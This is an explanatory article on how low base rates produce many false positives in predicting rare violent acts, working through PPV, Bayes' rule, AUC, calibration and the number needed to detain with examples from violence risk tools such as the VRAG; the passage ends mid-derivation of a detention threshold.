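# Low base rates and false positives in predicting rare violent acts

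## What does it mean to predict violence, and how is a prediction scored?

Violence risk assessment estimates how likely a person is to harm others within a given period. Psychiatrists and psychologists do much of this work, and courts, hospitals and parole boards use the results to decide whom to detain, whom to release and on what terms. These predictions are statistically difficult because serious violence is uncommon. The rarer an act is, the larger the share of people judged dangerous who would never have committed it.

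### Who makes the predictions

Predictions of violence inform different kinds of decisions. Under the Mental Health Act 1983 in England and Wales, approved professionals can detain people with a mental disorder because of the risk they pose to themselves or others, even if they have not committed a crime. American lawyers call this civil commitment. A criminal court can also send an offender to hospital instead of prison. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* (Roychowdhury and Adshead, 2014) describes how a judge can then add a restriction order, which may have no end date, after hearing from psychiatrists that the defendant poses a risk of serious harm. Critics object that patients under these orders usually stay in hospital for much longer than a prison sentence would have lasted.

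Risk assessment informs admission, day-to-day management and discharge in secure hospitals, according to *A Clinical Feasibility Study of the Forensic Psychiatry and Violence Oxford (FoVOx)*, which tried out one of the newer tools. The Parole Board for England and Wales decides whether to keep detaining prisoners on indeterminate sentences and some on fixed ones. *Does Risk Formulation Help Independent Review Board Decisions on Release of Prisoners?* is a qualitative study of how useful board members find psychologists' explanations of a prisoner's risk. Judges also weigh the risk of violence in bail and sentencing, according to *The Use of Structured Professional Judgement*, which applies the field's methods to dogs that bite.

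Clinicians have not always welcomed the task of predicting violence, because it may harm the patient's interests, but they can rarely refuse it. In the Tarasoff case of 1976, the Supreme Court of California held that therapists have a duty to protect people whom their patients endanger. In Britain, an internal inquiry usually follows when a psychiatric patient kills someone, and sometimes an external one does too.

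### Two kinds of risk tool

For many years, clinicians judged dangerousness by forming an opinion. This was quick and allowed for the particulars of the case, but two clinicians could reach different answers about the same patient, and neither could show how they had reached theirs. Risk tools are structured procedures that replace or constrain that opinion. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) cites a count of more than 400 such tools. Nearly all belong to one of two kinds.

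Statistical tools, which the literature calls actuarial, estimate risk much as an insurer does when pricing a policy. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) is a well-known example. *Are tools that assess risk of violent radicalization fit for purpose?*, a protocol for a systematic review, describes how such tools work. Developers identify items that correlate with later violence and fix a weight for each in advance. An assessor then scores the person under strict coding rules that leave little room for opinion, adds up the items, and looks up the total in a table of norms to find the risk level. Because items are chosen only for their correlation with violence, nobody has to explain why they matter, and the results can look odd. Roychowdhury and Adshead mention a finding that people who had killed a woman reoffended less than people who had killed a man, so having a female victim would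 lower a killer's estimated risk. They also stress that a score describes a group. It gives the proportion of people with similar characteristics who commit the act, but cannot settle whether a particular person will.

In structured professional judgement, the clinician judges the risk but must consider a specified set of factors. With the HCR-20 (Historical, Clinical and Risk Management), the assessor gathers background information and rates each item on a list as absent, partly present or present. The items are drawn from the broad research literature rather than tuned to a single sample, and the assessor can add factors specific to the case. The assessor then writes a formulation, which explains how the factors might combine to produce violence, against whom and how soon, and gives a final rating of low, medium or high that isn't calculated from the item scores. This discretion can introduce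 bias, but *“Don’t know” scores should be considered when assessing violence risk for youth*, a study published in 2026, reports that the two kinds of tool predict about equally well, and that treatment settings tend to prefer structured judgement because it helps staff plan care. In one survey cited in the FoVOx study, 90% of medium secure units in the UK reported using tools of this kind.

Predictions from statistical tools and structured judgement can be scored the same way, because both ultimately divide people into two groups. A statistical tool counts people as high risk if they score at or above a cut-off. Structured judgement counts them as high risk if they are rated "high", although someone still has to decide how to classify the people in the middle.

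### The act, the group and the period

A prediction of violence means little unless it specifies the act, the group of people, and the period. The base rate is the share of that group that commits the act within that period. Violence in general has no single base rate, and small changes in the wording of these definitions can change the rate substantially.

Durose, Cooper and Snyder (2014), in *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 30 States in 2005*, used criminal records to estimate how many of 404,638 people were arrested in the five years after they left American prisons. Police arrested 28.6% of them for a violent offence, including 23.0% for assault, 5.5% for robbery and 0.9% for homicide. If a parole board wants to predict arrests for assault over five years, the base rate is 230 in 1,000. For homicide over the same period, it is 9 in 1,000. For homicide within one year, it is a little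 under 2 in 1,000, assuming homicide arrests are spread evenly over the five years. Narrowing the offence and the period therefore lowers the base rate for the same people by a factor of more than 100.

The choice of group matters as much. Walter, Carr and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple adverse outcomes following first discharge from inpatient psychiatric care*, followed 62,922 Danish patients after their first stay in a psychiatric hospital. Within ten years, 10.5% had committed a violent crime and 0.17% had committed a homicide. Among people of the same age and sex with no earlier psychiatric admission, the figures were 1.6% and 0.010%. The former patients were about 17 times as likely to kill, but fewer than 2 in 1,000 did so within the decade. The calculations below use the base rate, which can be tiny even when the relative risk is high. The rate of violent crime among patients also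 differed widely by sex, at 17.9% for men and 3.5% for women.

The base rate also does not rise in proportion to the length of the period. In *Absolute risks of self-harm and interpersonal violence by diagnostic category*, Mok, Walter and colleagues (2023) found that 4.2% of the men among the same Danish patients committed a violent crime within one year of discharge. The ten-year base rate was only about four times as high, partly because the study counts each person once and partly because offending was most frequent soon after discharge. *Mortality, Rehospitalisation and Violent Crime in Forensic Psychiatric Patients Discharged from Hospital* reports the same slowing among forensic patients, who typically enter hospital through the courts. Of these patients, 28.6% committed a new violent offence within five years and 35.7% within ten.

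Studies also differ in what they count as having committed the act. The American figures count arrests, which include some innocent people and leave out violence the police never learned about. The Danish figures count crimes in a national register, using a definition of violence that includes threats and carrying a weapon in public. The MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study, which followed more than 1,000 discharged American patients for a year in the 1990s, instead interviewed patients and their families. It found substantially higher base rates than an earlier American survey. But *Mental illness and reduction of gun violence and suicide* points out that many of the MacArthur patients lived in poor, high-crime neighbourhoods, so it is hard to know how much of the difference comes from the method rather than the place.

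### Scoring a prediction

In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 30%, 300 will commit a violent act and 700 will not. That rate is close to the five-year figure for any violent offence among both the released American prisoners and the forensic patients. An assessor applies a risk tool to all 1,000 people and flags everyone at or above the cut-off as high risk. Roychowdhury and Adshead cite accuracy figures for one such tool, the VRAG, from the psychiatrist Alec Buchanan. At one cut-off, it flagged 73% of the people who became violent and left 63% of the others unflagged. If the tool is equally accurate in this group, the outcome is as follows.

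| | Committed a violent act | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 219 | 259 | 478 |
| Not flagged | 81 | 441 | 522 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The 259 people in the top row who did nothing violent are the false positives. Four measures can be calculated from the table, each by dividing one cell by one total.

Reading down the columns gives sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people who commit the act that the tool had flagged (219 of 300, or 73%). Specificity is the share of people who do not commit the act that the tool had not flagged (441 of 700, or 63%). Both measures group people by what they later did, which nobody knows at the time of the decision.

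A parole board knows only whether the tool has flagged the prisoner, so it needs to read along the rows. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who commit the act, is 219 out of 478, or 46%. The negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged people who do not commit it, is 441 out of 522, or 84%.

Readers often confuse the false-positive rate with the share of flagged people who are false positives, and the confusion can do real harm in a courtroom. The false-positive rate is one minus specificity. It is the share of non-violent people whom the tool flags, here 259 out of 700, or 37%. The share of flagged people who are false positives is 259 out of 478, or 54%. An expert witness can correctly tell a judge that the tool has a false-positive rate of 37%, but the judge would be wrong to conclude that a flagged defendant has a 63% chance of being violent. The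 chance is 46%. Because the false-positive rate is calculated only from people who will not offend, it can stay the same as the act becomes rarer, while the share of flagged people who are false positives rises far above it.

It also helps to compare each figure with what it would have been without the tool. If the board had picked 478 people by lottery, about 30% of them would have gone on to be violent, so a PPV of 46% is an improvement, though not a large one. Roychowdhury and Adshead give an example with a base rate of 10% in which half of the flagged patients become violent. That is five times the rate in a group picked by coin toss, so they are wrong to liken the result to tossing a coin. The NPV should likewise be compared with the 70% of an unassessed group who would have been non-violent anyway. Overall accuracy, the share of all 1,000 people whom the tool classed correctly, is the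 least useful figure. Here it is 66%, whereas an assessor who flagged nobody would have been right about 70% of them but missed every violent person.

### Moving the cut-off

All of these figures except the base rate depend on the chosen cut-off. The table below shows the same 1,000 people under three cut-offs. The middle row repeats the VRAG figures. The other two rows are invented, but they follow the pattern expected from a tool of moderate accuracy.

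| Cut-off | People flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Violent people missed | False positives | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 690 | 90% | 40% | 30 | 420 | 39% | 90% |
| Middle | 478 | 73% | 63% | 81 | 259 | 46% | 84% |
| High | 190 | 40% | 90% | 180 | 70 | 63% | 78% |

Raising the cut-off from middle to high produces 189 fewer false positives but misses another 99 people who will be violent. Lowering it does the reverse. A cut-off low enough to flag everyone has a sensitivity of 100% and a PPV of 30%, which is the base rate. The false-positive rate can be misleading on its own. At the high cut-off it is only 10%, yet 70 of the 190 people flagged, or 37%, are false positives. At the low cut-off these two percentages happen to be almost equal, at 60% and 61%, which makes them easy to confuse.

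Changing the cut-off trades one sort of error for the other without making the tool any better at telling people apart. Researchers therefore often report the AUC, a single figure for how well a tool ranks people across all possible cut-offs. Less often, they report calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed frequencies.

The right cut-off depends on the decision being made. Ogonah and colleagues argue that services should not let a tool influence how long patients stay in hospital unless studies have shown it to have high sensitivity, and that they should use one for discharge planning or allocating resources only if it has high specificity. They add that there is no agreed standard for how high is high enough. In practice, staff have an incentive to set cut-offs low. Roychowdhury and Adshead, drawing on the forensic psychiatrist Anthony Maden, observe that a missed case is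 visible and leads to an inquiry into the staff, whereas a false positive harms the patient. False positives are also hard to spot, because a detained patient who hurts nobody looks the same whether or not the detention prevented an attack.

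## Why do accurate tests give mostly false positives when the event is rare?

In a group with a base rate of 30%, the VRAG has a PPV of 46%. Suppose a hospital uses it, at the same cut-off, on 1,000 patients of whom only 40 will commit a violent act. The tool flags 73% of the 40, or 29 people, and 37% of the other 960, or 355 people. Only 29 of the 384 people flagged will be violent, so the PPV falls to 8%. The tool separates violent from non-violent people as well as before, but the PPV is lower because a much smaller share of the patients are violent.

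### From the base rate to the PPV

Bayes' rule gives the general formula for getting from sensitivity, the chance that the tool flags someone who will commit the act, to the PPV, the chance that someone it flags will commit the act. The PPV equals the share of the group who will commit the act and are flagged, divided by the total share who are flagged.

The people in the first share amount to the base rate times the sensitivity. The tool also flags some people who will not commit the act, and they amount to one minus the base rate, times the false-positive rate. So:

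PPV = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate]

For the hospital above, that is 0.029 ÷ (0.029 + 0.355), or 8%.

The same result is easier to use in odds, as Vrieze (2016), in *Base Rates and Bayes’ Theorem*, a set of lecture slides for psychologists, shows. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. In this form:

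odds after a flag = odds before × (sensitivity ÷ false-positive rate)

The term in brackets, called the likelihood ratio, measures how many times more likely the tool is to flag someone who will commit the act than someone who will not. For the VRAG figures it is 73 ÷ 37, or about 2, so a flag roughly doubles the odds of violence, whatever the starting odds. Doubling odds of 3 to 7 raises the probability from 30% to about 46%, but doubling odds of 1 to 24 raises it only from 4% to about 8%. This assumes that the tool works equally well in both populations, which a careful user would check.

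### One test at four base rates

The next table uses a better test than the VRAG, with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Its likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 20, or 4. Each row covers 100,000 people.

| Base rate | Will commit the act | Correctly flagged | False positives | PPV | False positives per person correctly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30,000 | 24,000 | 14,000 | 63% | 0.6 |
| 4% | 4,000 | 3,200 | 19,200 | 14% | 6 |
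| 0.1% | 100 | 80 | 19,980 | 0.4% | 250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 8 | 19,998 | 0.04% | 2,500 |

These base rates are realistic. The second is close to the one-year rate of violent crime among the discharged Danish men, and the last matches the ten-year homicide rate among comparable Danes with no psychiatric admission.

As the base rate falls, a test correctly flags fewer people and produces more false positives. *Measuring people’s covariational reasoning in Bayesian situations* works through this pattern for a breathalyser. The growth in false positives soon becomes negligible. Between the last two rows they increase by only 18, because almost everyone in both groups is harmless. The number of people correctly flagged falls from 80 to 8, and the PPV falls tenfold as a result. Once an event is this rare, the PPV is close to the base rate times the likelihood ratio. A flag from this test still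 quadruples the risk, but only from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000.

The psychiatrist George Szmukler, whom Roychowdhury and Adshead cite, has used this point to argue that even a highly accurate tool would lead psychiatric services to restrict many patients needlessly.

Raising the test's sensitivity barely improves its PPV. If the test caught all ten people in the last row who will commit the act, its PPV would rise from 0.04% to 0.05%. Raising specificity helps far more, but a specificity of 99% would bring the PPV to only 0.8%. A PPV of 50% would require a specificity of about 99.992%, so the test could wrongly flag no more than 8 of the 99,990 people who will not commit the act.

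Some medical tests reach that sort of figure. *Systematic Review of Newborn Screening Programmes for Spinal Muscular Atrophy* covers screening for a rare inherited disease that wastes the muscles. The reviewers could calculate the PPV for 26 studies. It was 100% in 15 of them and ranged from 4% to 95% in the other 11, where each study found so few cases that a handful of false positives could lower it substantially. A test for a rare condition can therefore have a high PPV. But these programmes look for a genetic fault that is already present when the baby's blood is tested. A future assault depends partly on quarrels, drinking and chance meetings that have not happened yet, so it is hard to see how any assessment made today could achieve comparable specificity.

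### Is the test better than always predicting "no"?

Someone who knows that an event is rare can predict "no" for everybody and nearly always be right. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, made this the standard that a psychological test has to beat. They were writing about signs, meaning test results that psychologists treat as evidence of some condition or future behaviour. A sign produces more correct predictions than a blanket "no" only when

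odds of the event > false-positive rate ÷ sensitivity

If we first predict "no" for everyone and then switch to "yes" for people with the sign, each person correctly flagged turns a wrong prediction into a right one, and each false positive turns a right prediction into a wrong one. The switch therefore increases the number of correct predictions only if the people correctly flagged outnumber the false positives, which means the PPV must be above 50%. *Bayes' Rule for Clinicians* (Westbury, 2010) sets out algebraic proofs to which Meehl and Rosen only allude.

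For the test in the table, the false-positive rate is one quarter of the sensitivity. True positives therefore outnumber false positives only when the odds of the event are better than 1 to 4, which means a base rate above 20%. For the VRAG figures, the base rate must be above about 34%. At a base rate of 30%, the tool therefore classified fewer people correctly than flagging nobody would have.

Vrieze gives an example from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire with a scale for detecting exaggerated symptoms. At one cut-off, the scale had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 68%. With a base rate of 45%, it classed 82% of people correctly, against 55% for a clinician who always said "no". With a base rate of 16%, its PPV was 38% and it classed 74% of people correctly, against 84% for always saying "no". A stricter cut-off raised the PPV to 50%, and both methods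 were then right 84% of the time, as Meehl and Rosen's condition implies.

Getting a lower percentage correct than predicting "no" for everyone is a poor reason to discard a test, because that percentage is a bad measure of performance on rare events. The test with 80% sensitivity and specificity classifies 80% of people correctly at every base rate in the table, but its PPV falls from 63% to 0.04% as the base rate drops. When violence is rare, the percentage correct depends almost entirely on how the test classifies people who are not violent.

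The percentage correct also treats missed cases and false alarms as equally bad. Vrieze uses invented harm scores to show how weighting them differently can change a decision. In the example, a patient is thinking about suicide, has a plan, and belongs to a group with a suicide rate of about 1%. If a missed suicide scores 1,000 and an unnecessary admission scores 1, admitting the patient has a much lower expected harm, even though about 99 in 100 such admissions will be unnecessary. If the scores are 225 and 100, not admitting the patient has the lower expected harm. A flag with a PPV of 1% can justify a phone call or an extra appointment, but it is not enough by itself to justify locking someone up.

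### A test for future killers

Meehl later applied this arithmetic to the law of detention, working with a law professor and a psychiatrist. In *On the Justifications for Civil Commitment*, Livermore, Malmquist and Meehl (1968) asked readers to assume that one person in 1,000 will kill, and that an exceptionally accurate test correctly classifies 95% of future killers and 95% of everyone else.

If the state tests 100,000 people, 100 of whom would kill, the test identifies 95 of those 100 but also wrongly flags 4,995 of the 99,900 who would not. The state would have to lock up 5,090 people to hold 95 killers, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 1.9%, and five killers would still be free. Livermore and colleagues contrasted this with the maxim that it is better for ten guilty men to go free than for one innocent man to suffer. They wrote that civil commitment would accept confining 54 harmless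 people for each dangerous one. They got 54 by dividing all 5,090 detainees by 95. Counting only the harmless ones gives about 53, which doesn't affect the argument.

Psychiatrists' decisions about individual patients also have a sensitivity and a specificity, whether or not anyone has measured them. Livermore and colleagues doubted that clinical judgement would improve the figures. Of the roughly 60 studies they knew of that compared it with statistical prediction, only one clearly favoured the clinicians. That count dates from 1968 and covers many kinds of behaviour besides violence, so it is better evidence about the psychiatry of that time than about structured judgement today.

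### Testing twice

If one flag is weak evidence, one remedy is to test the flagged people again. When the two tests' errors are independent, the odds after the first flag become the starting odds for the second, and the likelihood ratios multiply in the odds form.

Petersen's online textbook chapter *Prediction* gives a medical example. In a population where 0.3% of people have HIV, a test detects 95% of infections, and 1% of everyone tested gets a positive result. Out of 100,000 people, 1,000 test positive, of whom 285 have HIV, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 28.5%. A second positive result raises the probability of infection to 98% if the two tests' errors are independent.

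That test has a likelihood ratio of more than 130. With a ratio of 4, repeated positive results raise the odds much more slowly. The following table shows the results of applying the test with 80% sensitivity and specificity to 100,000 people with a base rate of 4%, assuming that every repeat is independent and that a service acts only on people flagged every time.

| Tests, all positive | Correctly flagged | False positives | PPV | Violent people missed |
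|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3,200 | 19,200 | 14% | 800 |
| Two | 2,560 | 3,840 | 40% | 1,440 |
| Three | 2,048 | 768 | 73% | 1,952 |

Requiring three positive results brings the PPV well above 50% but misses nearly half of the people who become violent. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, it would take seven positive results in a row for the PPV to pass 50%, and only about 21% of the people who commit the act would test positive all seven times. A service could instead act on, say, five positives out of seven, which would miss fewer of these people but flag more harmless ones.

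The assumption of independence is weak because violence risk tools use many of the same facts, such as earlier convictions and drug misuse. Someone with a bad record who has since settled down is likely to be a false positive on more than one tool. If the second test flagged exactly the same people as the first, the PPV would stay at 14%. If it instead flagged 90% of the first test's true positives and 60% of its false positives, the PPV would rise to only 20%, half of what two independent tests would achieve. Vrieze warns that valid, independent tests are rare, and that correlated ones are hard to combine because the correlation may differ between people who have the condition and people who do not.

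A first test can still be useful for deciding whom not to assess further. *A Novel Approach to Determining Violence Risk in Schizophrenia* developed a stepped strategy using data on 13,806 discharged patients. The first step is a screen of five items that staff can find in routine records: male sex, a previous conviction, young age, alcohol abuse and drug abuse. Of the 2,359 patients who scored below the cut-off, six were convicted of a violent offence within a year, or about 1 in 400. Among those at or above it, about 1 in 100 were convicted. A PPV of 1% would be a very poor basis for detention, but here a positive result leads only to a fuller assessment. Staff must still spend time assessing a large group of patients, nearly all of whom will not be convicted of violence that year, and the screen missed the six low scorers who were.

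### Changing the group, the period or the act

The other remedies raise the base rate without changing the test. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a meta-analysis, found likelihood ratios of roughly 6 to 10 for the algorithms it reviewed. If such an algorithm predicts suicide within a year in the general population, where the base rate is 1 in 10,000, its PPV is between 0.06% and 0.10%. For suicide among people who have just left hospital after treatment for self-harm, the base rate is 2% and the PPV rises to between 11% and 17%. For another episode of self-harm among similar patients, the base rate is 16% and the PPV is between 53% and 66%. Even with a likelihood ratio of 50, far above what the meta-analysis found, the PPV for suicide after discharge would be only 51%.

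Livermore and colleagues also considered narrowing the group, as the move from the general population to discharged patients does. They assumed, without supporting data, that people with paranoia kill at five times the normal rate. Detaining all of them would confine 199 people who would not kill for each one who would. Using the 95% test within that group would cut the number to about ten, far fewer than the 53 when the test is applied to the general population.

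Selecting only the people with the highest predicted risk may miss most of the violence. *Improving risk prediction accuracy for new soldiers in the U.S. Army* ranked soldiers using administrative records and survey answers. The 5% of men with the highest predicted risk accounted for 39.5% of the physical violence that men committed, about eight times their share. But only 3.4% of them were violent, and the other 95% of men accounted for more than 60% of the violence. Widening the group to the top 15% captured 56.3% of the violence, but only 1.6% of that larger group were violent.

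Narrowing the group tested can also make the test less informative. If a service assesses only young men with convictions, youth, sex and convictions no longer distinguish one person from another, and a tool built on those items will have a lower likelihood ratio within that group than in the wider population. A state's choice of which groups to examine also raises a question of fairness. Livermore and colleagues objected that researchers could already identify groups of people without mental illness in which 50% to 80% would soon commit crimes, and that nobody proposed to detain them in advance.

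Lengthening the period also raises the base rate, which for violent crime among the discharged Danish men was 4.2% over one year and 17.9% over ten. If the test with 80% sensitivity and specificity worked equally well over both periods, its PPV would rise from 15% to 47%. The PPV of the schizophrenia screen also tended to rise over two and five years. But asking about a longer period doesn't make the men more dangerous on the day of the assessment. To prevent an act at any time in the next decade, a hospital might have to hold a patient for the whole decade, and a score based on his life today would probably be poor at predicting what he does in the ninth year.

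Broadening the predicted act is the easiest way to raise the PPV, and the most likely to mislead a court. Among the released American prisoners, the five-year base rate was 0.9% for homicide and 28.6% for any violent offence, so the same test would have a PPV of 3.5% for homicide and 62% for any violence. Most of that 62% would be arrests for assault. If the broader test flags future homicide suspects as often as it flags other violent people, fewer than 2% of the prisoners it flags will be arrested for homicide. That is lower than the 3.5% for a test aimed at homicide alone, because the broader test also flags many people who will commit lesser violence. A judge who mistakes the 62% for the risk of homicide will overestimate that risk more than thirtyfold.

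## What do AUC, calibration and the number needed to detain each reveal?

The PPV of a test can be 3.5% or 62%, depending on which act a court wants to predict. It also depends on how violent the group is, so two studies of the same tool can report very different PPVs. Researchers therefore usually compare tools by their AUC, which stays the same when only the base rate changes. But the AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people. Calibration measures whether the percentages attached to the scores are correct. Neither measure gives the number of people a hospital would have to detain to prevent one person's violence.

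### Comparing people in pairs

Calculating an AUC requires each person's score and a record of whether that person later committed the act. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) reprints suitable data for the VRAG. The data cover 618 violent offenders, grouped into nine categories of rising risk and followed for several years.

| VRAG category | People | Violent again | Share violent again |
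|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 71 | 6 | 8% |
| 3 | 101 | 12 | 12% |
| 4 | 111 | 19 | 17% |
| 5 | 116 | 41 | 35% |
| 6 | 96 | 42 | 44% |
| 7 | 74 | 41 | 55% |
| 8 | 29 | 22 | 76% |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Total | 618 | 192 | 31% |

To calculate the AUC, the researcher pairs each of the 192 people who were violent again with each of the 426 who were not, which makes 81,792 pairs. A pair scores one point if the violent person is in the higher category and half a point if they are in the same category. Each violent person in category 8, for example, adds 419 points from pairs with non-violent people in lower categories and 3.5 points from ties with the seven in category 8. Dividing the total of 62,500 points by the 81,792 pairs gives an AUC of 0.76. A tool that ranked people at random would get about 0.5, and one that placed every violent person above every non-violent person would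 get 1.

AUC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every cut-off. A cut-off that includes only categories 8 and 9 flags 16% of the violent people and 2% of the others. Lowering it to category 5 flags 81% and 40%. The area under the curve equals the share of points won in the pairs.

The AUC does not depend on the base rate because each comparison involves one violent and one non-violent person. Suppose the group had contained 100 times as many non-violent people, spread over the nine categories in the same proportions. The base rate would fall from 31% to 0.4%. The numbers of pairs and points would both rise a hundredfold, so the AUC would still be 0.76. But the PPV of a flag for categories 8 and 9 would fall from 82% to 4%.

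In practice, a less violent group may also have a different mix of scores. *Predictive Validity Performance Indicators in Violence Risk Assessment* (Singh, 2013) therefore describes the AUC as resistant to changes in the base rate but not fully independent of it.

This resistance made the AUC attractive. Researchers had previously reported sensitivity, specificity and predictive values at a single cut-off, which made it hard to compare studies with different cut-offs or rates of violence. Singh traces the change to articles published in 1994 and 1995 that recommended the AUC for violence research. Singh, Desmarais and Van Dorn (2013), in *Measurement of Predictive Validity in Violence Risk Assessment Studies*, found that all 47 validation studies they reviewed reported an AUC but did not define it consistently. According to Singh, more than half of such studies report no other measure of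 accuracy.

### What a good AUC can hide

A hospital deciding whom to detain has to pick one cut-off, and it may want a strict one. We can work out what an AUC implies at any cut-off if we assume that the scores of violent and non-violent people follow two normal curves of equal width. This assumption fits the VRAG well. With an AUC of 0.75 and a specificity of 63%, it gives a sensitivity of 73%, which matches the VRAG figures in the earlier examples, taken from *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients* (Buchanan, 2008).

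Under this assumption, the AUC determines how far apart the two curves are. An AUC of 0.72 means the average violent person scores 0.82 standard deviations above the average non-violent person. If the hospital flags 5% of non-violent people, its cut-off is 1.64 standard deviations above their average. That is 0.82 standard deviations above the violent group's average, so only about 21% of violent people score that high. Bayes' rule then gives the PPV at any base rate. The table repeats the calculation for an AUC of 0.90.

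| AUC | Sensitivity at a 5% false-positive rate | PPV at a 30% base rate | PPV at 4% | PPV at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 21% | 64% | 15% | 0.4% |
| 0.90 | 57% | 83% | 32% | 1.1% |

At this cut-off, the tool with an AUC of 0.72 misses 79% of the people who become violent, and when the base rate is 0.1% it produces more than 240 false positives for each person it correctly flags. An AUC of 0.72 therefore does not mean that the tool is right 72% of the time. Even with an AUC of 0.90, about 99 of every 100 people flagged at the lowest base rate would be false positives. An AUC that high would be exceptional for a violence risk tool, since the validation studies that Buchanan cites from after 2000 report AUCs from 0.61 to 0.82.

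A similar gap appears in OxMIV, an existing online calculator that estimates the risk of violent crime among people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. *Prediction of Violence, Suicide Behaviors and Suicide Ideation*, a study of offenders with psychosis, cites a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 94% for it, but a PPV of 11%. Those figures imply a base rate of about 1%.

Singh uses an invented example to show that a tool can have a perfect AUC and a useless high-risk category. On the Static-99, a tool for men convicted of sexual offences, a score of 6 or more counts as high risk. Suppose 100 men leave prison and only one reoffends. He scored 5, and the other 99 scored between 0 and 4. The AUC is 1 because the reoffender scored higher than everyone else, but nobody scored high enough to be classed as high risk.

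### Do the percentages match what happens?

Halving every predicted risk would leave the AUC unchanged, because everyone would stay in the same order. A court that relies on the percentages themselves also needs to know about calibration.

To check calibration, researchers apply the tool to a new group, sort the members into bands by predicted risk, and follow them over time. They then compare the predicted number of violent people in each band with the actual number. The E/O index summarizes this comparison by dividing the expected number by the observed number, so a figure above 1 means the tool overstated the risk. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test checks whether the gaps between the two numbers are larger than chance would explain. It can miss even a large gap in a small study, so passing it is weak evidence of good calibration.

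A tool that is well calibrated on average can also be wrong about particular kinds of people. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, imagines a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on alternate days. The forecasts are right on average, but it rains on either all of the odd-numbered days or none of them. Similarly, a tool that gave each of the discharged Danish patients the group's ten-year rate of violent crime, 10.5%, would be well calibrated overall, but it would overstate the women's rate of 3.5% threefold and understate the men's rate of 17.9%. Its AUC would be 0.5, because it would rank nobody above anybody else.

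A tool can also rank people well but get the percentages wrong. In *Discrimination and Calibration Properties of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide–Revised*, Wirove, Olver and Haag (2022) used the VRAG's successor, the VRAG-R, to score 478 people in Alberta whom courts had found not criminally responsible because of mental disorder. The VRAG-R ranked them well but substantially overstated how many would be violent. Wirove and colleagues also cite a study of high-risk sexual offenders in which 54% of people in the top category were violent again within five years, compared with 80% in the tool's published norms.

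The tool's developers had worked with violent offenders in Ontario. Wirove and colleagues note that people found not criminally responsible reoffend less than ordinary offenders, perhaps because they were less dangerous to begin with, and perhaps because review boards release and supervise them carefully. If supervision is the reason, the tool may have correctly estimated how often they would have reoffended without it. Comparing predicted and observed rates cannot distinguish between these explanations.

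Recalibration corrects the percentages without changing the ranking. In its simplest form, it adjusts for a different base rate:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the act in the new group ÷ odds of the act in the original group)

Suppose a tool built in a group with a base rate of 30% estimates someone's risk at 50%. In a population with a base rate of 10%, the same score means a risk of about 21%. This assumes that the scores separate violent from non-violent people equally well in both places. With enough local data, researchers can check that assumption and re-estimate how steeply risk rises with the score.

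For rare acts, there may never be enough local data. In a hospital with 1,000 patients and a base rate of 0.1%, researchers would expect one patient to commit the act, which is far too few to check the percentages for separate risk bands. Recalibration may also need repeating because, as Imrey and Dawid point out, estimates can go out of date as violence in the wider society rises or falls.

### The number needed to detain

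The number needed to detain re-expresses the PPV as a count of people. A companion figure, the number safely discharged, does the same for the NPV. Singh gives these formulas:

number needed to detain = 1 ÷ PPV

number safely discharged = [1 ÷ (1 − NPV)] − 1

If a board detained everyone in VRAG categories 6 to 9, it would hold 208 people, of whom 114 would otherwise have been violent, so the number needed to detain is 208 ÷ 114, or about 1.8. It would release 410 people, of whom 78 would be violent and 332 would not, so the number safely discharged is 332 ÷ 78, or about 4. For the hospital where 40 of 1,000 patients will be violent, the same calculations give a number needed to detain of about 13 and a number safely discharged of about 55.

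The number needed to detain depends on the base rate and the cut-off, so it means little without them. Buchanan takes a base rate from a trial of antipsychotic drugs, in which 3.6% of patients assaulted someone with a weapon or caused serious injury within six months. A hospital using the VRAG figures would have to detain 15 patients to prevent one from committing this kind of violence. If it chose patients at random, it would have to detain about 28. The tool nearly halves the number, but 14 of the 15 would still be false positives.

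The formula assumes that detention always works. If detention prevented only half of the violence, perhaps because patients attacked staff or other patients instead, the number would double. The formula also counts violent people, although Singh defines the measure as the number detained to prevent one incident. These match only if each violent person would commit exactly one act. If each would commit three, a hospital would need to detain only a third as many people per act prevented.

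The length of detention also matters. Holding 15 patients for six months each adds up to seven and a half years of detention. Two tools with the same number needed to detain can lead to very different losses of liberty if they predict violence over different periods.

### How much risk justifies intervention?

Singh observes that interpreting the number needed to detain is a moral question. Some people would accept the needless detention of five people to stop a sixth from being violent, and others would not. Arithmetic cannot settle that disagreement, but someone who has decided how to weigh needless detention against violence can use it to calculate a cut-off.

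Let N be the harm of detaining someone who would not have been violent. Let M be the harm of releasing someone who will be, after subtracting the harm that detention would have done to that person. If someone's risk is p, releasing them has an expected harm of p × M, and detaining them has an expected harm of (1 − p) × N. Detention is the less harmful choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × N

which rearranges to

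p > N ÷ (N + M)

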